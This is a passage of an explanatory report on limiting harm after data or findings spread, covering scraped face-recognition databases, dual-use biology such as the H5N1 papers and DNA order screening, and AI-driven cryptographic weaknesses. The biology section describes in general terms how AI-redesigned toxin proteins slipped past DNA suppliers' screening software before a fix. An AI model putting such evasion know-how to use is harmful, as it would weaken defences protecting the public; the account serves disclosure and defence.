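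Adults with few photos online can still be found, because a search needs only one usable picture. A person who avoids social media may still appear on an employer's website or in the background of a stranger's holiday photo. Even without a name attached, a background photo can show where the person was and with whom. The group with no public photos is probably small in rich countries but should be much larger worldwide, since over two billion people still don't use the internet.

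Face recognition also becomes less accurate as the stored photo ages. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2* (2019), the US standards institute NIST tested recognition software on police mugshots taken up to 18 years apart. Errors rose steadily with the years between the two photos, but how much they rose depended heavily on the software. The more accurate programs made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. Suppose a good system misses 2% of people when their stored photo is recent and five times as many when it is 18 years old. It would still find 90% of people from the older photos.

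Better software can also cancel out the effects of ageing. A company that keeps the original photos can compute new templates whenever a better program appears, so a picture from 2015 may be easier to match today than it was in 2020. Templates stolen without the photos lose their value sooner, because those made by one program generally don't work in another.

A stored photo of an adult stays useful for decades, but children's faces change much faster. Deb, Nain and Jain's *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* tested software on photos of 919 children aged 2 to 18, taken over periods of up to six years, and found that accuracy fell as the time between photos grew. A scraper that has only a picture of a girl at four may not be able to recognise her at 16, but one that collects a new picture every year always has a recent one to match.

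Stopping the scraping partly protects children already in the database, because their stored photos go out of date. It protects adults much less, since their appearance changes slowly.

### Altering photos before posting them

Some people have tried to protect themselves with programs such as Fawkes and LowKey, which change photos slightly before their owners post them. An altered photo looks almost the same to a human, but a recognition system computes a misleading template from it. That template should be too different to match one computed later from an ordinary photo of the same person, such as a security camera image. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

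Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both programs on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For 20 of the celebrities, one at a time, they altered all the photos they treated as posted by that person and checked how often a system failed to recognise the person in unaltered ones. They then averaged the results.

| Recognition system | Program used on the photos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no countermeasures | Either | 55–77% errors, against 8% for unprotected people |
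| The same model, retrained on altered photos | Either | No more errors than for the average person |
| Model that the new Fawkes was designed to fool | New Fawkes | 100% errors |
| The same | Old Fawkes on half the photos, new on the rest | 6% errors |
| MagFace | New Fawkes | Protection fails |
| Adapted version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI | LowKey | Protection fails |

The retraining was easy because anyone can use the programs that alter photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran other people's photos through them and taught the model to give similar templates for the altered and unaltered versions. They also trained a detector with 99.8% precision, meaning that almost every photo it flagged had been altered. A company could use such a detector to discard a person's altered photos and keep the unaltered ones. The police might also take an interest in people who had tried to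 hide.

A scraper can defeat an altered photo by waiting. Once it has copied the photo, the person can't change the alteration, but the company can keep trying new recognition software. The alteration would have to fool every future system for as long as the person's face stays much the same. This is why people who had used the old version of Fawkes couldn't regain their privacy by switching to the new one.

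Tests on curated celebrity photos may make the scraper's job look easier than it is. But the tests also altered every photo, which favoured the person being protected. A single unaltered picture was enough to break the protection, and most people already have one online. A company could use photos from before the first photo-altering programs appeared.

Newer programs of this kind face the same problem. LightShed, presented in 2025, detects and removes similar alterations that artists use to keep their work out of AI training. It recognised pictures altered with the popular program Nightshade 99.98% of the time. These pictures were artworks, not faces, but the artist also had to choose an alteration first, and the other side could study it afterwards.

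Covering the face completely avoids this weakness. A parent who puts a sticker over a child's face before posting a picture leaves no face for later software to analyse. Wearing a mask in front of a camera can also work, because the recognition system has to be in place before the wearer chooses the mask. But few people would want to wear one every day.

The programs may even leave some people worse off. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that cautious users will post photos they would otherwise have kept private. They conclude that protection has to come from the law.

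### Banning the scraping

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. "Untargeted" means collecting every face available, as Clearview does, instead of looking for a particular person. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

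As worded, the ban covers building or adding to a database, but not searching photos a company already has. Other EU law may forbid those searches, but the new ban by itself gives companies that scraped early an advantage over newcomers. The ban also applies mainly to systems that companies sell or use in the EU. An American firm that collects Europeans' faces for American police may fall outside it, and the record of the earlier fines suggests that such a firm might ignore the ban even if it applied.

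The ban should do more to stop companies that want to operate in Europe, including start-ups that would otherwise build their own collections. Banning Clearview alone would protect few people, because a rival could collect much the same photos from the same public pages. A ban on the practice itself could protect most people not yet in any database, provided governments enforced it.

Social networks can also help by hiding young people's profiles from strangers, which keeps their photos away from crawlers in every country, including those without a scraping law. This protects only new photos and old ones nobody has copied, and a friend can still undo it by posting photos of them on a public profile.

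### Asking for consent

Illinois has had a biometric privacy law since 2008. It requires a private company to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a deliberate one, so they don't have to wait for a regulator to act.

Everalbum's app shows that laws on biometric data can change what a company does. From 2018 it let users choose whether to turn face recognition on in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU, all of which had such laws. Everyone else got it automatically and couldn't turn it off until April 2019.

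But Everalbum knew its users and could ask them. A scraper has no contact with the people in its photos, so a duty to obtain consent amounts to a ban on scraping them. Clearview collected Illinois residents' photos regardless, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. Their settlement of May 2022 required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out. A company can find someone's entries only by searching for their face, so the person has to hand over a photo in order to disappear from the results. (A proposed nationwide settlement, which an appeals court rejected in July 2026, wouldn't have placed any new limits on the business.)

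American law requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information, which includes face templates under rules that companies had to follow by April 2026. In a 2022 case over a diet app, the FTC also ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete the algorithms it had built with children's data.

These rules cover information that a service collects from a child. They do little about a photo that a grandfather posts on his public page, where a crawler can find it. A general ban on scraping faces would protect more children from this than a rule about children's apps.

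### Limiting what people can search for

Unlike a ban on collection, a limit on use can stop people from searching the 70 billion photos Clearview says it already has, so it protects people who have been in the database for years.

The most important example is the ACLU settlement, which permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to the database except in line with the Illinois law. According to noyb, companies such as Walmart and Bank of America had used the service. Hamilton writes that, since the settlement at the latest, Clearview's only customers have been federal and state government agencies and their contractors. So a shop can no longer use Clearview to identify everyone who walks in, even though the company still has their photos. Clearview also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, ending in May 2027.

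Other limits apply to particular searchers or victims. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. PimEyes, a public search engine for faces, said the same year that it would block searches for children's faces. The block depends on software guessing the child's age correctly, and PimEyes could drop the block at any time.

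The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except in a few listed situations, such as searching for a missing person. In the United States, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI system's conclusion. The case concerned Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in the town of Florence arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead.

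According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's own policy already treated a face match only as a lead for further investigation. If the detective ignored that policy, it wasn't enough on its own. The threat of having to pay damages may make the next detective more careful, which would protect people the system misidentifies but not a protester it identifies correctly.

Limits on use become more valuable as searches become more powerful. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that in September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that extends a match to possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. Even if Clearview scraped no more faces, the tool could increase the harm from a photo it scraped in 2019, so a ban on collecting faces wouldn't prevent that added harm.

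| Measure | Does it protect people not yet in the database? | Does it protect people already in it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU scraping ban | Yes, where governments can enforce it | Only as their photos age, mainly children |
| Illinois consent law | Yes, if companies obey it | Yes, through lawsuits and the opt-out |
| Ban on private searches | Yes, if someone scrapes them later | Yes, but not from the police |
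| Rule against arrest on a match alone | Yes, if someone scrapes them later | Only from false matches |

Limits on use depend on whoever holds the photos. They can expire, a new government can repeal them, and a thief who copies the database won't follow them. If a company never collected a child's photo, none of these events can expose the child through its database.

Police and soldiers also use these databases in ways that many people would want to keep. Biometric Update reports that 18 Ukrainian government agencies used Clearview during the war with Russia and identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers. A limit on use can allow such searches and forbid a shop's, whereas stopping all collection would gradually make the database less useful for both. This would happen slowly for adults, because their old photos continue to match their faces for a long time. The case for stopping collection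 is much stronger for young children, who can't agree to any of this and whose photos soon become outdated.

### Templates that can be replaced

Many people will still give their faces to a phone, a bank or an airport, which needs a template to recognise them. The operator can store the template in a form that can be cancelled if someone steals it. Suppose Anna's template is (1, 4, 2). The operator scrambles it with a secret key that moves the first number to the end and then reverses the sign of the new first number, which gives (−4, 2, 1). If Anna's next scan gives (2, 4, 2), the same key turns it into (−4, 2, 2). The distance between the two scrambled templates is 1, the same as between the originals, so the system still recognises her.

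If a thief copies the stored list, the operator changes the key. The new key might give (2, −1, 4), which is more than seven units away from the stolen version, so the thief's copy no longer matches. Real systems need much stronger scrambling, since anyone could soon work out a simple reordering. They must also store the key separately from the templates.

The method suits new enrolments, where one operator controls both the camera and the database, and it puts no burden on the person. Operators have to adopt it before a theft, because a thief who already has the unscrambled template can keep using that template. The method does not protect against scraping, since anyone who has Anna's photo can compute an ordinary template from it.

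## What can be protected after a dangerous biological finding is published?

A face database spreads only when somebody copies the file, but people can learn a biological finding without seeing the paper. A reader can explain it to them from memory, and other laboratories that hear only that an experiment worked will know it is worth trying.

Suppose a laboratory withholds a dangerous result while five others work on the same problem, each with a 20% chance of solving it in any year. The chance that none of them has solved it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, after one year and 11% after two. Withholding a finding can therefore at most delay its spread. But there is usually still a lot to protect after publication, because a finding harms nobody until someone applies it.

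### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams independently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the nearly 600 known to have caught it. Both teams wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

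In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It was the board's first such request. The next month, leading flu researchers agreed to stop these experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The request came after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September, and after editors, reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. Officials also had no practical way to give the missing details only to those who needed them, such as health agencies in countries with infected poultry. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them with parts missing.

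At the end of March the board examined revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that his virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many people had believed. The Dutch government still required him to get an export licence before he sent the final text to *Science*, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

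Cutting details from the papers would have protected people only until someone else repeated the work, and two teams had reached similar results in the same year. The rules for later experiments had a more lasting effect. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the dual-use research they were funding, and in 2013 the health department added a special review for experiments like the two on H5N1. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it replaced that pause with case-by-case review.

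The rules changed again in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, on the principles behind the new policy. One is that some research is too risky to pursue, including dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Another is that researchers, institutions and funders are all accountable for evaluating and reporting risky work.

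A funding rule can stop a laboratory from producing a more dangerous result than those in the 2012 papers, so nobody has to decide whether to withhold it. The rule can't make the 2012 findings secret again. It applies only to work that the funder pays for, so a private laboratory or another country can carry on. It can also stop useful research, and this loss is hard to measure because nobody knows what the cancelled experiments would have found.

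### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

Fabio Urbina and three colleagues decided for themselves what to withhold when they published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* in 2022. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs. For a conference on threats from new technology, the company had adapted one of its models to propose toxic molecules, and the paper described the result.

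The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the model generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted to be more toxic. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but nobody made or tested any of the candidates, so it did not establish how toxic the new molecules would be. Urbina and his colleagues published the work as a warning and withheld the operational details. They pointed out that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

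If the list of molecules took six hours to generate, withholding it delays a capable group by little more than six hours. This does more to hinder someone who couldn't run such a model, though that person would probably struggle to make the molecules anyway. Using a design requires making the physical substance, which takes ingredients, equipment and skill. A supplier can refuse to sell the ingredients regardless of how the customer got the design. Biologists rely on suppliers in a similar way when they order DNA.

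### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Laboratories often buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens, and they may also check who the customer is. This screening grew out of a dual-use finding in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed how someone could misuse the technology. By the middle of that decade, private groups had developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

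In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI could get a toxin past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. AI tools for designing proteins, many of them free to download, can change a protein's building blocks while trying to preserve its shape. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, and named the work the Paraphrase Project. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, first produced thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. They tested the filters of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and the redesigned versions got through, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

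The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people. The team generated about 76,000 redesigned versions and ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The *Science* news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reports that the worst tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

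The makers of the software then updated it. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the update, so about 3% still got through. The updated software was also better at detecting genes that the team had broken into fragments.

All of this work was done on computers, and nobody made the proteins. Many of the redesigned versions may not work as toxins, so the share of designs that slipped through screening overstates the share of usable toxins. Attempts to make such proteins also seem rare so far. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and helped with the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. Screening companies can count only the attempts they notice, but a large number would be hard to miss.

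### Who learned about the flaw first

The team had to tell enough people to get the software repaired without telling anyone who might exploit the flaw. Jacob Beal, whose company makes one of the screening tools, saw little point in keeping the flaw secret from people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours. The team borrowed the procedure for disclosing software flaws. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes how it contacted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and alerted biosecurity experts in US federal agencies.

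The work took ten months. By the time *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, DNA companies around the world had received the update, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. This is a much better record than that of Project Glasswing, where maintainers have yet to patch most of the reported flaws. But the Paraphrase team had only one kind of flaw to deal with, and the few organisations that made the screening tools were taking part in the study.

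The paper also left out some of the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds this material and checks who is asking for it and why. The material is divided into tiers, with stricter checks for the more hazardous ones. The arrangement includes money to keep it running and a procedure for releasing material that no longer seems dangerous.

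Officials had no tiered access system in 2012, when they had to choose between publishing the flu papers in full and cutting them for almost everyone. Under tiered access, an approved researcher can still leak the data, and a capable group can generate its own with public tools. The system mainly keeps a ready-made collection of designs away from people who could not easily produce one.

The software update protects even against someone who already has the design tools, since that person still has to order the DNA. It would work just as well if the withheld data leaked. Its main weakness is that it does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders.

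### The American rules on DNA orders

Until recently the US government relied mostly on suppliers' own assurances. A framework of April 2024 directed recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screened orders, and a presidential order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace it (both dates are from the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by ASPR, the federal preparedness office). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in phases and should apply in full from October 2027.

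NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.)

| Who | Duty under the new policy |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life-science funding | Buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers |
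| Suppliers | Send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) to a verified screener, check customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years |
| Makers of benchtop synthesis machines | Make the machines refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Screeners | Report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |
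| NIST, the US standards institute | Write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks |

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, so buyers won't have to judge a company's claims themselves.

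The reporting duty could matter as much as better software. Suppose each order for a redesigned toxin has an independent 3% chance of getting past the screener. Someone who could place ten orders without consequences would have a 26% chance of getting at least one through. If police stop the buyer after the first flagged order, the chance drops to about 3%, because the first order has to get through. This assumes the authorities act quickly and the buyer can't order again under another name, which is why the policy also requires suppliers to check their customers.

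The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only federally funded buyers. A private company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Synthesis machines that laboratories already own are another gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on coverage in *Science*, reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require it.

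The experts 王 quotes mostly agree on the policy's general direction. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, though he finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that it focuses on synthetic DNA when scientists can alter organisms in many other ways.

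### Extending screening to other buyers and countries

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers and require audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge the pending House and Senate bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

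Mandatory screening has wide support. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, together with Nobel laureates and heads of American DNA companies (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an obvious interest in a rule that burdens another industry, but the heads of DNA companies signed even though their own firms would bear that burden, perhaps because careful firms currently compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

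Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders but doesn't compel them. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it before suppliers have to comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. That should work for large exporters, but it gives no incentive to a company that sells only in its own region.

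*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and nine in ten of those passed the tests, 72% of companies would catch a dangerous order, and a buyer who picked a company at random would have a 28% chance of success. But a buyer who knew which companies were careless could go to one of them, so another target is to keep enough uncertainty about which companies screen well that a bad actor can't easily pick one that doesn't.

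### What screening can do about older findings

The 2012 flu papers and the protein design tools that Microsoft used are still available. Screening can reduce the harm from both because it checks DNA orders placed after publication. Publication can even help screeners, who can add a published sequence to their list but can't look for one that only an attacker knows about. It also helps attackers, so the outcome depends heavily on whether screeners get the sequence first.

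Screening DNA orders could still protect a very large number of people at a small cost per order. The main uncertainty is whether a buyer who is refused will get the DNA another way, such as by trying another company, using a machine that a laboratory already owns, or starting from a natural sample. Screening is probably most effective against someone working alone without a well-equipped laboratory, and least effective against a government that has one.

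IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* treats screening as a way to gain time while other defences improve. It counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security, so a modest amount of money could make a large difference.

Screening software also has to keep up with designs that look less and less like anything in nature. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre in response to the Paraphrase study thought it would be a significant challenge to predict which future synthetic proteins might be dangerous. Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company could use the mark to recognise where a design came from. But the mark appears only in designs from tools that add it, and anyone with an older open tool can keep using it. The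 company therefore couldn't tell from a missing mark whether a sequence came from nature, an old model or a person.

### Leaving pathogen data out of biological models

Some developers try to make their models less useful for harm by leaving dangerous data out of training. Some language model developers filter their training text, and the developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA published in 2025, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants.

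Leaving viral data out of a model's training seems a weak protection while that data is public, because a little further training can restore the missing knowledge, as it did in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. An older model trained on viral data is also available. Leaving the data out still prevents some accidents and makes casual misuse harder.

Vaccine designers would also have to retrain a filtered model before starting work, and they are far more numerous than attackers.

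### Restricting only the new data

In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that governments should focus their controls on new data. Their "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels, would leave nearly all biological data open. The strictest controls would apply to small, newly produced collections that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect its ability to spread or cause disease. Old data would stay open, because trying to recall it would be hopeless. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also treats governing biological data as a separate part of prevention, alongside controls on AI tools and DNA orders.

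Restricting access to a dataset can work for longer than keeping an idea secret. Anyone who hears that an experiment is possible can try to repeat it, but a group that hears a dataset exists would still have to reproduce the measurements, which might take thousands of experiments and a high-security laboratory. Fewer groups can do this than can retrain a model over a weekend, though a government probably could.

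How much a restriction on new data protects depends on what that data adds to what is already public. Suppose a model trained on public data correctly predicts the effect of 60% of changes to a virus, and adding the new data would raise that to 80%. A perfect restriction would keep only the extra 20 percentage points from unapproved users. If better methods later reach 75% with public data alone, the restriction would protect only five points. It is therefore most valuable for measurements that nobody could work out from public data, and it has to start before the laboratory shares them.

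A restriction on new data also gives currently approved institutions an advantage over others. A university in Indonesia may encounter more bird flu than one in Boston, yet have more trouble proving to a foreign committee that it deserves access. Delays do harm in an outbreak, when scientists need to share data on a new virus within days. An exemption for outbreak data would help, but it would lift the restriction on some of the data that people worry about most.

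Reviewers could also step in before anyone produces the data or trains the model. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes "upstream" reviews, which weigh a biological model's risks and benefits early in its development. These reviews resemble the funding rules that followed the H5N1 papers. They are difficult because the same ability can often be used to help or harm. A model that designs antibodies to stop a flu virus from infecting cells may also help someone do the opposite. Reviewers would therefore need to judge how a model is likely to be used, which they can only guess at such an early stage.

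### Does secrecy slow down defence?

Many scientists opposed cuts to the flu papers because health laboratories were already watching for dangerous changes in bird flu and might miss them if they didn't know what to look for. The same objection applies to AI in biology. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes how designed proteins can capture a biological agent to make it easier to detect, and how others could treat infections by binding to viruses. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threat to biosecurity.

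The objection is strong against permanent secrecy and against rules that lock out whole fields. It is weaker against a short delay that gives defenders the details first. The Paraphrase team's silence didn't slow the repair, because the people who had to make it already knew about the flaw. Publishing ten months earlier would have revealed the flaw to every interested reader while the software still missed most redesigned versions of some toxins.

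That answer works best when the defenders are few and easy to identify. A handful of organisations could repair the screening tools, but hundreds of laboratories in dozens of countries watch for bird flu, and a secret shared with all of them would probably leak. It also requires somebody to recognise that a finding is a flaw others can fix. There was no update to send out for the altered flu virus, and the main benefit of the research was better surveillance and vaccines, which take years, so a ten-month delay would have achieved little.

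Secrecy can also exclude people who could have helped. A scientist at a small company might have seen a better way to catch the missing 3%, but couldn't suggest it without knowing about the problem. Wittmann and colleagues addressed this by publishing the general result after the repair and letting researchers apply for the rest. Keeping everything secret indefinitely would leave outside scientists unable to help.

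Some defences do not depend on secrecy. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparations and other measures against pandemics, whatever their origin. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons are shown to work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would combine prevention with disease monitoring, tracing the source of an attack, and response plans. A vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software update and may not match the next virus. But a well-prepared hospital can treat victims of a natural outbreak as well as an attack, and its preparations remain useful even if someone evades DNA screening.

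## Which secrets can still be protected when encryption is found to be weak?

DNA suppliers can still refuse orders after a dangerous biological finding comes out, but a weakness in encryption can expose messages sent years before anyone discovered it. A better method can protect new messages, but an eavesdropper who recorded the old ones still has copies encrypted with the weak method.

Most private traffic on the internet depends on public-key encryption. Each recipient has a public key, a number anyone can use to lock a message, and a linked private key, a number that unlocks it. The public key is safe to share because computing the private key from it means solving a mathematical problem that seems to take far too long. In RSA, an older method, the problem is factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 is harder, and nobody has published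 a practical way to do it for numbers hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs shorter keys. Browsers and messaging apps use these methods to agree on a temporary secret key, then encrypt the conversation with a faster cipher such as AES. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, and Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might solve them.

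### Reading old messages later

Suppose a clinic sends a patient's HIV result to a specialist in 2026, and someone tapping the cable stores the encrypted data. If a way to compute private keys from public ones appears in 2030, the eavesdropper can work out the temporary key from the stored data and read the result. Even if the clinic adopts better encryption in 2028, it can re-encrypt only its own copy. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

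Few eavesdroppers could read everything they have stored, though. Many systems use a new temporary key for each conversation, so an attacker has to break each key separately. If each break takes a lot of computing, the attacker will decrypt diplomats' conversations before those of clinics.

| What needs protecting | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|
| Messages not yet sent | Use a new method at both ends |
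| Messages an attacker has recorded | Change the secret if possible, otherwise hope it goes out of date first |
| Files on the owner's disks | Re-encrypt them, which doesn't affect stolen copies |
| A device that uses an old signature method to check updates | Update or replace it before someone forges an update |
| Cryptocurrency behind an old key | Move it to a new address before a thief does |

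Replacing a password makes the old one useless to anyone who later decrypts a recorded message containing it, but a patient can't replace a diagnosis. Some owners of old bitcoin may have had this in mind on 3 December 2026, when they moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets to a more secure type of address. The wallets had been inactive since the currency's first year, and the transfers came hours after a US government warning about encryption, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The old keys are still on public record, but breaking them would no longer give anyone access to those bitcoins.

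### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to one line. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate to a new method, and z the years until someone can break the old one. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

Suppose the clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5, and the encryption is broken in 12. Some records are at risk because 10 + 5 is more than 12. A record sent today stops being sensitive in year 10, two years before the break, and one sent at the end of year 2 stops being sensitive just as the break arrives. Records sent in the three years between then and the end of migration will still be sensitive when an eavesdropper can read them, but later records are safe.

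In general, x + y − z is the number of years' worth of records lost, assuming someone recorded them all. With x still at 10:

| Years until the break | Lost if migration takes 5 years | Part of that loss already sent | Lost if migration takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 12 |

Migration can't protect records the clinic has already sent, but it protects one more year of records for each year sooner it finishes.

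How much of the loss can be avoided depends on how long the secrets must be kept. If the encryption is broken in two years and migration takes four, a company that must keep its price lists secret for one year loses three years' worth of data, none of which it has sent yet. A spy agency that must hide informants' names for 25 years loses 27 years' worth, 23 of which it has already sent. Faster migration would therefore save a much larger share of the company's secrets than of the agency's.

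### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Until 2026, people mostly expected the break to come from quantum computers, which would solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves much faster than ordinary computers. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to withstand attacks from quantum ones.

Researchers then began using AI to find cryptographic weaknesses without a quantum computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither result affected systems in use.

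Other results stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both assessments can be true, because a weakness that hardly anyone can exploit today is still serious for a secret that has to last 25 years.

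The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. OpenAI also seems to have restricted such research internally. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

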